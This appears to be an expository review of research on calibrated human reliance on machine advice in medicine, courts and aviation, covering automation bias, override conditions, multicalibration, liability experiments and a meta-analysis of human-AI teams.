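# Calibrating human reliance on machine advice in high-stakes decisions

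## What it means to rely on a machine's advice correctly

Doctors, judges, pilots, soldiers and welfare caseworkers now make many of their decisions with advice from a machine. The machine may be a simple alarm or a large statistical model, but a person still makes the final decision, and lawmakers often count on that person to catch the machine's errors. Calibrated reliance, which many researchers call appropriate reliance, means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the person can tell the two apart. Research on calibrated reliance grew out of aviation and industrial process control, and much of its vocabulary is older than the AI systems researchers now apply it to.

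The machine that records an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, can also print an interpretation. Suppose it prints "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners because it raises the risk of stroke, but the patient's rhythm is normal. A doctor who accepts the printout and prescribes blood thinners exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong readings of this kind in a quarter of cases and prescribed needless heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

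Reliance means acting on a machine's advice, as when a doctor records the machine's diagnosis and prescribes based on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition later work still uses, describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the time available. A doctor who distrusts the machine's diagnosis may still follow it at three in the morning when no cardiologist is on call. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation between people's trust scores and their behaviour (r = 0.425). Trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the system, which makes a trust questionnaire a weak substitute for a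 record of what people did.

### Four outcomes and the person's first answer

The machine's advice is right or wrong, and the doctor follows it or rejects it.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) uses much the same definitions and reports that over-reliance is the most frequent error in experiments with AI advice. When more than two answers are possible, rejecting wrong advice is only a partial success, because a doctor can reject the machine's wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one.

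A single overall score may not show whether people got better at following correct advice or at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to a machine's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), so the gain must have come from cases where the machine was right.

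When a machine wrongly labels a heart tracing "atrial fibrillation" and a doctor writes the same diagnosis, the doctor may have copied the machine or made the same mistake independently. Only an answer given before the doctor saw the advice can show which happened. Most experimenters therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice, and let the person revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this stepwise design in 20 of the 22 papers it reviewed.

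Schemmer and colleagues turned the design into two measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of all cases where it was right and the advice was wrong. Neither measure counts cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong.

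Suppose Doctor A and Doctor B each see 20 tracings that the machine has misread, and each ends up with the machine's wrong diagnosis on 10 of them. Judged only by their final decisions, both over-rely on the machine half the time. But Doctor A had misread 8 of the 20 unaided and kept 10 of the 12 correct readings, for a relative self-reliance of 83%. Doctor B had read all 20 correctly and kept only 10, for a relative self-reliance of 50%. The machine's advice did much more harm to Doctor B's diagnoses, while Doctor A probably needs practice in reading tracings. This measure requires a first answer given without the advice, which hospital records seldom contain because working doctors often see the printout along with the tracing. Asking for a first answer may itself change how people treat the advice.

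Even with the first answer in hand, hindsight is a poor judge of reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in the literature. Teams of people and machines often do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, which suggests that people should follow the machine more. When researchers sort the errors, however, the main loss turns out to come from wrong advice that people accepted. Guo and colleagues start instead from a *reliance level*, the probability that a person adopts the machine's answer given that it differs from their own:

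γ = Pr(final decision = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance on a machine's advice is the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would show. People can lose accuracy by relying on the machine too much or too little. They can also lose accuracy by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this second kind of loss discrimination loss.

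Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree about whether each of 100 tracings shows atrial fibrillation, and the machine is right about 70 of them. A doctor who sides with the machine on a random 70 will be right about 58 times. A doctor who sides with it on exactly the 70 it got right will be right all 100 times, at the same reliance level. A doctor who always follows the machine will be right 70 times, which is better than random selection, even though each of the 30 errors counts as over-reliance. This is why the definition of calibrated reliance includes a qualification. Someone who follows a reading that had a 95% chance of being right has decided sensibly, even if the reading proves wrong.

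"Calibration" can also describe a property of the machine. A machine has good confidence calibration if, for example, about 80% of the predictions to which it assigns an 80% probability turn out to be correct. This does not guarantee that people will rely on the machine correctly. A doctor might never read the perfectly calibrated percentages that an electrocardiograph prints. Another doctor might make good use of a machine that prints no percentages, having learned that it tends to misread patients with a tremor. Good confidence calibration also does not guarantee useful advice. If 80% of the patients in a clinic have a condition, a program that prints "80%" for each of them is perfectly calibrated but does not help the doctor tell which patients have it.

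### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe single decisions. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that may lie behind them.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to. With prescribing software, a doctor makes the first kind of error by dropping a drug the patient needs after a false alert, and the second by missing a dangerous prescription because the software raised no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds, and participants whose software failed to alert them missed more prescribing errors than participants with no software.

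Omission errors fit the table of four outcomes if the absence of an alert counts as advice that all is well. They may be harder to prevent than errors caused by false alerts, because a false alert gives the doctor something to check. The concept comes from aviation, where Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that response rates with the aid were far lower than those of volunteers who relied on the instruments alone.

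Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. The test is whether the person would have taken the same advice from a human. A cardiologist who overrules a machine's correct reading because they trust their own judgment more has under-relied on the machine. But if they would have overruled a junior colleague just as readily, algorithm aversion doesn't explain the decision.

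### From Fitts's list to the ironies of automation

Engineers asked how to divide work between people and machines long before computers gave much advice. Fitts (1951) edited an American report, *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, that listed 11 statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling large amounts of information over long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at applying force quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things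 at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Prolonged monitoring is not on the human side of the list, though automation regularly leaves that job to people. The 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when these broke down, and it noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control. Later critics, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, objected to the idea of fixed strengths, arguing that giving a task to a computer changes the work that remains and creates new human weaknesses. Fitts called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a rough description of what engineers actually automate, which seems fair, but they also note that by 2011 computers had surpassed people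 at some perceptual tasks, including face recognition under certain conditions.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation changes the work of human operators, mainly in industrial control rooms. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Their main tasks are to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

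Taking over from automation requires skills that automation has allowed to decay. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it oscillating. An operator who has monitored for years may have become inexperienced again, and will struggle to tell whether odd readings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not acquire. Operators also lack a current picture of the process when they take over. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Because a take-over usually means that something has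 gone wrong, the operator also needs more skill than average.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems for them, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Requiring people to log readings does little to help, since they can copy out figures without taking them in.

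Bainbridge's argument about checking is the most relevant to advice. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgment was inadequate for the task, it is a doubtful standard for accepting or refusing the computer's answer. Bainbridge called checking the computer in this way "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, give operators the least practice and so may need the greatest investment in training.

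The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor a task instead of doing it. This applies only imperfectly to advice, because a doctor who reads every tracing before looking at the printout stays in practice. But Bainbridge wrote that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who generate their own actions, and that they get no practice in thinking. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

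### Misuse, disuse and trust that fits the machine

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field four terms for how people use automation and how that use goes wrong. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, which false alarms commonly cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so some apparent operator failings begin with decisions made by designers and managers.

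Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 is faulty, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the alarm is being reasonable, but will still miss the real fault.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches the machine's capability. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Lee and See add two other properties. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with differences in capability, and specificity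 is how far that trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A doctor may know that the electrocardiograph is right nine times in ten without knowing which readings to check. That doctor's average trust is well calibrated, but it does nothing to reduce the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues describe.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

In a court, a hospital, a cockpit or a military operation, an error can kill someone or take away their liberty, so a rate of over-reliance that would hardly matter in choosing a film becomes serious. Someone who follows a bad film recommendation also learns something about the recommender that evening, while in high-stakes settings feedback often comes late or never. If a patient takes blood thinners needlessly and does not bleed, the doctor sees no sign of the mistake. A judge who detains a defendant on a machine's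 warning cannot learn what that defendant would have done if released. Lee and See count a machine's past performance among the main bases of trust, but people in these settings may never see much of it.

Time is often short as well. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem-solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and tight time limits among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Its hypothetical example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. In war, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, machines can shorten the sequence leading to a strike from hours to minutes or even seconds, which raises doubts about how much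 control a person can exercise in real time.

Responsibility still tends to fall on whoever made the final decision. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work the same column cites, calls this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, the human in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for the whole system's failure, including errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

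## Theory: why even a careful person finds calibration hard

A person who checks a machine's advice will catch some of its errors but also reject some of its correct answers. Checking improves decisions only if the errors caught outweigh the correct answers rejected. This becomes less likely as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject.

### When an override helps

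Suppose a machine reads heart tracings and answers yes or no to the question of whether the patient has atrial fibrillation. A doctor reviews each answer and can override it. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. The final decision is therefore correct if the machine was right and the doctor left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the doctor caught the error:

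joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The machine alone would have been right in a share *a* of cases. Review adds (1 − a)h to that and subtracts af, so it helps only if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct. A doctor who catches 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers has a ratio of 12. If the machine is 80% accurate, the odds are 4 to 1, and the doctor's review raises accuracy to 88%. In 1,000 tracings, the doctor corrects 120 of the 200 errors and spoils 40 of the 800 correct answers. If the machine is 95% accurate, the odds are 19 to 1, and the same doctor, with the same skill, lowers accuracy to 93.25% by correcting 30 of the 50 errors but spoiling about 48 of the 950 correct answers. The break-even point is a machine accuracy of about 92%.

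Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the doctor's overrides are right. With the 95% machine, only 39% of them are. A doctor who is less accurate than the machine can still meet this condition by overriding rarely and for strong reasons, but overriding at every disagreement replaces the machine's accuracy with the doctor's own.

The formula treats *h* and *f* as fixed, though they probably change with the machine. A better machine may make errors that are harder to spot, and its reviewers have less reason to look for them. Both effects would lower *h*, and with it the break-even point.

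### Following more advice and making better decisions

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can vary between people who follow the same amount of advice. It plots final accuracy against adherence, the share of the machine's recommendations that people follow, and the possible results for a given machine fill a tilted rectangle. If a machine is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven recommendations the person follows.

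A line through the middle of the rectangle represents people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, like the doctor in the earlier example who sided with the machine at random. Their expected accuracy rises steadily with adherence, so an explanation or training course that only made them more compliant would make them more accurate. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might conclude that their judgment had improved.

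Schoeffer and colleagues also find that a person cannot beat the machine if their adherence falls below 2a − 1, where a is the machine's accuracy. This minimum is 40% for a machine that is 70% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. It follows from the override condition. More than half of the overrides must be right, so there must be fewer than two overrides for every error the machine makes.

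In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people follow half the recommendations of a 70% accurate machine and are right half the time. One intervention cuts adherence to 30%, another raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. Out of 100 cases, the first group catches all 30 of the machine's errors but rejects 40 correct answers. The second group catches no errors and rejects ten correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues give the first group a perfect score for quality of reliance, because nobody could do better at that level of adherence. That seems generous, since both groups would have been right more often if they had always followthe machine. But the first group may still be preferable if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

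For yes/no decisions, researchers can work out these figures from three totals. The share of all cases in which people followed correct advice is

(final accuracy + adherence + machine accuracy − 1)/2

and the other three outcomes follow by subtraction. Unlike relative self-reliance, this calculation does not require a first answer given without the machine, but someone must still establish the right answers afterwards.

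### When some mistakes cost more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it can be a misleading goal. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the familiar example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so most positive results are false. The test is about 90% accurate overall. A doctor who dismissed every positive result would be 99% accurate but would miss every cancer.

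The override condition can take account of costs if it is applied separately to each of the machine's answers. Suppose the machine says "no disease" and is right 95% of the time when it does so. Missing a sick patient is ten times as costly as ordering a needless test. Overriding the machine to order a test is then worthwhile if

h/f > odds that "no disease" is right × (cost of a needless test / cost of a missed case)

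which here is 19 × 1/10, or 1.9. The doctor with a ratio of 12 easily passes. For every 1,000 such answers the doctor finds 30 missed patients, worth 300 needless tests, and orders about 48 tests that turn out to be needless. Accuracy falls, yet the review is well worth having unless the doctor's time costs more than the saving.

Overrides in the other direction are harder to justify, given the same consequences of error. If the machine predicts disease and is right 95% of the time, cancelling the test is worthwhile only if the ratio exceeds 190. A hospital might reasonably let this doctor add tests but not cancel them.

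McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, express the same trade-off as a threshold. A decision-maker should take the precaution whenever the probability of the bad outcome exceeds

cost of a needless precaution / (cost of a needless precaution + cost of a missed danger)

In this example, the threshold for ordering the test is 1/11, or about 9%. When the machine's result is "no disease" and the doctor disagrees, the probability of disease rises from 5% to about 39%, so the doctor should order the test even though the machine is still more likely to be right.

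### Counting the same evidence twice

To judge when an objection is strong enough, the doctor has to combine the machine's answer with their own reading. The right way to combine them depends on how much evidence they share.

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have the condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. The doctor notices a sign on the tracing that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The machine then reports that the patient has the condition, and its report, taken alone, also has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the machine used independent evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If its report was based only on the sign the doctor had already seen, the probability stays at about 31%.

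A doctor who treats patients when the probability is above 50% would treat this one in the first case but not in the second, even though the printout looks the same in both. Most real cases probably lie between the two. If the machine's report has a likelihood ratio of 2 once the doctor has taken the sign into account, the probability is about 47%.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, call the failure to allow for this overlap signal dependence neglect. They model a person's belief as

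log posterior odds = b × log(likelihood ratio of the machine's report) + d × log(odds based on the person's own evidence)

An ideal reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and takes account of what they already know when calculating the machine's likelihood ratio. Someone who gives the machine too little weight relative to their own evidence has *b* smaller than *d*. Someone with signal dependence neglect calculates the machine's likelihood ratio as if they had no evidence of their own.

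A person who gives the machine too little weight, but otherwise reasons correctly, moves towards the right belief and stops short. If the advice changes their decision, the full evidence would have changed it too, so access to the machine can only help. A person who counts evidence twice can move past the right belief and make a worse decision than they would have made alone. The doctor at 31% would correctly have withheld treatment, but they count the machine's redundant report as new evidence, raise their belief to 64%, and treat. Agarwal and colleagues found both mistakes among professional radiologists. They conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the machine alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better.

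The doctor is also a weaker check when they and the machine rely on the same evidence. If a patient's tremor produces a pattern that both mistake for atrial fibrillation, the doctor will see the machine's answer as confirmation. The doctor's general accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to *h*, the share of the machine's errors they catch.

### Why a well-calibrated machine is not enough

Even a doctor who carefully reads a machine's well-calibrated percentages may be unable to make the best use of them. This table divides 400 hypothetical patients equally among four cells, according to what the machine prints and what the doctor thought beforehand.

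| | Machine prints 40% | Machine prints 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor doubts the condition** | 10% have it | 80% have it |
| **Doctor suspects the condition** | 70% have it | 40% have it |

The machine is perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of having the condition, 80 have it, and of the 200 it gives a 60% chance, 120 do. The doctor's hunches are also informative. The condition is present in 55% of the patients the doctor suspects of having it and in 45% of the others. The bottom right cell might contain patients whose tremor has misled both doctor and machine.

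If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the patients in the top right and bottom left cells, which gives the right decision for 300 patients. But under this policy, a doctor who suspects the condition would have to treat when the machine prints 40% and not treat when it prints 60%. A sensible doctor becomes more willing to treat as either the machine's confidence or their own increases, and no policy that does this gives the right decision for more than 280 patients.

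Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations in which no sensible policy is optimal, even when the machine is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. The machine's percentages are right on average across all patients, but may be wrong among patients about whom the doctor has a particular level of confidence. These situations lack a property they call human-alignment, which means that the true probability never falls when the machine's confidence and the person's confidence each rise or stay the same. With perfect alignment, some sensible policy is always optimal.

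One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which adjusts the machine's percentages until they are right within each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the machine would show the suspicious doctor 70% and 40% instead of 40% and 60%. The machine would need the doctor's opinion as an input, so the doctor would have to record it before seeing the advice.

A later experiment suggests that alignment matters but that this remedy has a modest effect. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Players saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's probability that the card was red, and could then revise their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the experimenters biased the sample of visible cards to vary how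 well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own. After a poor first guess, players in the better-aligned groups went on to make the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

These groups also differed in how misleading their own cards were, so alignment may not explain the whole gap. A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison because its players saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the experimenters had adjusted the AI's percentages by multicalibration. The largest violation of alignment shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, and players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer adjustment, which would need more data on how people judge cases alone.

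### Learning from rare errors

Doctors find it hard to learn from experience when to trust an accurate machine, because it makes few errors to learn from. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a machine is 98% or 99% accurate. The difference matters because the override condition requires a ratio of 49 in the first case and 99 in the second. Checking 50 answers and finding them all correct does little to settle the question, since a 98% accurate machine has a 36% chance of such a run and a 99% accurate machine has a 61% chance.

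By a standard calculation, the doctor would need about 1,000 verified cases to have an 80% chance of recognising a 99% accurate machine as the better kind and no more than a 5% chance of mistaking a 98% accurate machine for it. At ten cases a week, that would take about two years, and the manufacturer may well change the software in that time.

Hospitals have a similar difficulty in judging their doctors. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, which makes it harder to tell which doctors improve on it. A machine that is 98% accurate makes about 20 errors in 1,000 cases. If a doctor catches 12 of them, the estimate of *h* is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) warns of this imprecision in comparisons between individual doctors and algorithms, especially when each doctor has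 handled few cases.

Overall accuracy is also only part of what the doctor must learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse how quickly anyone could learn the best response to each combination of their own confidence and the machine's. They measure the cost of learning as regret, the total value lost compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. If the person has |H| levels of confidence, the machine has |B| and there are T cases, then for any method of learning some situation exists in which the expected regret is at least of the order

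√(|H| × |B| × T)

With five levels of human confidence and ten levels of machine confidence, a person may have to learn about 50 combinations. Perfect alignment reduces this to five cut-offs in machine confidence, one for each level of human confidence, because the person should always act above the cut-off and never below it. A machine that displays its confidence in very fine steps may therefore be harder to learn from unless it is aligned with its user.

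This analysis assumes that the person always learns the right answer, whatever they decided. That is realistic for a doctor who starts antibiotics while waiting for a laboratory culture, since the result arrives either way. A judge, however, sees how defendants behave only after releasing them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The judge can see when releasing someone against the machine's advice was a mistake, but not when a detention was needless, so even an honest review of past cases may lead the judge to defer to the machine too much.

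The machine's errors can also distort what people learn from using it. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using one AI trained on balanced data and another trained on too many dengue cases. Participants' reliance became better calibrated over time with the balanced AI, but the unbalanced AI disrupted calibration.

People may also learn less because they check less. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an "accuracy paradox", in which an assistant that is always right may teach people less about judging for themselves than one known to err. People who have found the assistant reliable can sensibly copy its answers, but according to the theory they learn mainly from checking, whatever prompts them to check. The theory implies that a hospital could preserve its doctors' judgment by prompting genuine checks, without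 making the machine less accurate.

### When overriding is risky for the person who does it

Even a judge who weighed all the evidence perfectly might follow advice too often. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant, with an algorithm that recommends one or the other. Suppose that releasing someone who would reoffend is three times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't. Under the threshold formula, the judge should then detain anyone whose risk of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

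The judge may also expect personal trouble, such as an audit or public outrage, if someone released against the algorithm's advice reoffends. If this trouble counts for 4 on the same scale, the judge's threshold for detention after a "detain" recommendation falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. If the judge takes the algorithm's view into account and puts a defendant's risk at 20%, the defendant therefore goes to jail. The judge has estimated the risk correctly but still over-relies on the algorithm. Better explanations of how the algorithm works would not change this decision.

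McLaughlin and Spiess call these recommendation-dependent preferences. They suggest that the preferences may come from fear of scrutiny, or from a general tendency to feel losses more keenly when measured against a recommended choice. The stronger the preference, the more the judge ignores what only they know, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. In some settings, this makes any recommendation worse than none. The effect is largest in difficult cases, where an error is likely whatever the judge decides.

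One proposal is that an algorithm should recommend detention less often if judges are afraid to overrule it, and should output "don't know" in borderline cases. Withholding a risk score gives the judge less information, but it may also free them to act on what they know themselves.

Experiments on medical blame partly support this account. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and harmed a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. When it recommended the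 standard dose, US participants rated accepting the advice at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it at 4.74. Both German groups showed the same pattern. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly.

A doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so the first comparison mixes two possible reasons for blame. Comparing cases where patients received the same nonstandard dose separates the two reasons. US participants rated that dose 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice. German physicians made a similar distinction, but German laypeople barely did (4.80 and 4.73). Following the advice seems to offer some protection, though the effect is moderate and the study measured opinions about an imaginary lawsuit.

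Other social pressures may be weaker but more common. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. Their decisions were less accurate because they cared how someone they had just met would see their choices. A professional who worries about seeming to approve every recommendation automatically might similarly override too many of them.

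### Should the machine have to be clearly better than people?

Because of difficulties like these, some researchers argue that, as a rule, no machine should advise on high-stakes decisions unless it is clearly better at them than people are. The underlying difficulty, which they call the control problem, arises when a machine is reliable enough to make its supervisors complacent but still fails often enough to need supervision. People stay alert when a machine fails often, and their inattention does little harm when it almost never fails. These researchers cite decades of research on aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, and they doubt that training can solve the problem, because experts become complacent too.

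The override formula shows when complacency outweighs an improvement in the machine. Suppose a doctor catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. If the machine's accuracy improves from 85% to 88% and the doctor stops checking, the final error rate rises from about 10% to 12%. If accuracy instead improves from 80% to 95%, the error rate falls from 12% to 5% even though the doctor stops checking.

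The rule may also offer too little protection. If doctors are right 85% of the time and a machine is right 95% of the time, the machine is better, but it is still wrong about one patient in 20, and its users may no longer notice its errors. Supporters of the rule sometimes speak of near-perfect reliability instead, a standard that would be safer but would exclude many more machines.

The main objection to the rule is that a person and a machine may do better together than either does alone, which is called complementarity. Suppose a doctor and a machine are each right 80% of the time but tend to fail on different patients. If the doctor overrides the machine only when confident, correcting 60% of its errors and overturning 5% of its correct answers, together they are right 88% of the time. The strict rule would exclude this machine. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that if an algorithm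 can stay neutral, and its neutrality brings the person no extra blame, then some way of giving recommendations does at least as well as the person alone and the machine alone.

That result shows what someone can achieve by combining the evidence correctly. Supporters of the strict rule doubt that people will do so day after day, and the findings of Agarwal and colleagues give them some reason for doubt. Experiments are needed to find out whether the doctor can keep the ratio of *h* to *f* high enough, and the answer may differ between hospitals.

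The two sides agree more than this suggests. Supporters of the rule accept that openly imperfect tools, such as predictions of reoffending, may sometimes be a useful second source of information if people use them very cautiously. They also favour giving the machine only the parts of a decision that it handles almost perfectly, so that nobody has to monitor it. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which receives about two million injury claims a year, planned such a system in 2018. Its program could approve simple claims but could not decline any, and it passed the rest to staff. A mistaken approval would cost the corporation money, but no injured person would lose cover because staff had missed the program's error.

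## Controlled experiments on how people respond to right and wrong advice

An experimenter knows the right answer to every case and can decide in advance when the machine will be wrong. Hospitals and courts can rarely do either, so much of what researchers know about reliance comes from experiments. On average, people in these experiments did better with a machine's advice than without it, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine.

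### The average result of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured how well people performed alone, the AI performed alone and people performed with the AI. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 results. Some experimenters counted correct answers and others measured the size of errors, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

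People working with AI outscored people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference. But they scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The relevant comparison depends on what an organisation is free to do. A court that must leave the decision to a judge can only ask whether advice improves the judge's decisions, and in these experiments advice usually helped. A clinic that can choose between a radiologist, a machine and the two together should care more about how the pair compares with the better of the two alone. But the clinic would need to know beforehand which was better alone, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues could tell from the results.

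The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), although people still benefited greatly from the advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a group of researchers who used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

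Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The override condition suggests another reason, which is that the same skill at spotting errors can make decisions more accurate with a weak machine and less accurate with a strong one. As machines overtake people at more tasks, adding a person will lower accuracy on more of them, unless people also become better at choosing when to override.

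The kind of task mattered too. When people chose between set options, as a judge or a radiologist does, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results this gain could be chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better, much as New Zealand's accident insurer planned to do. Only three of the experiments had tried such a fixed division, too few to show whether it works.

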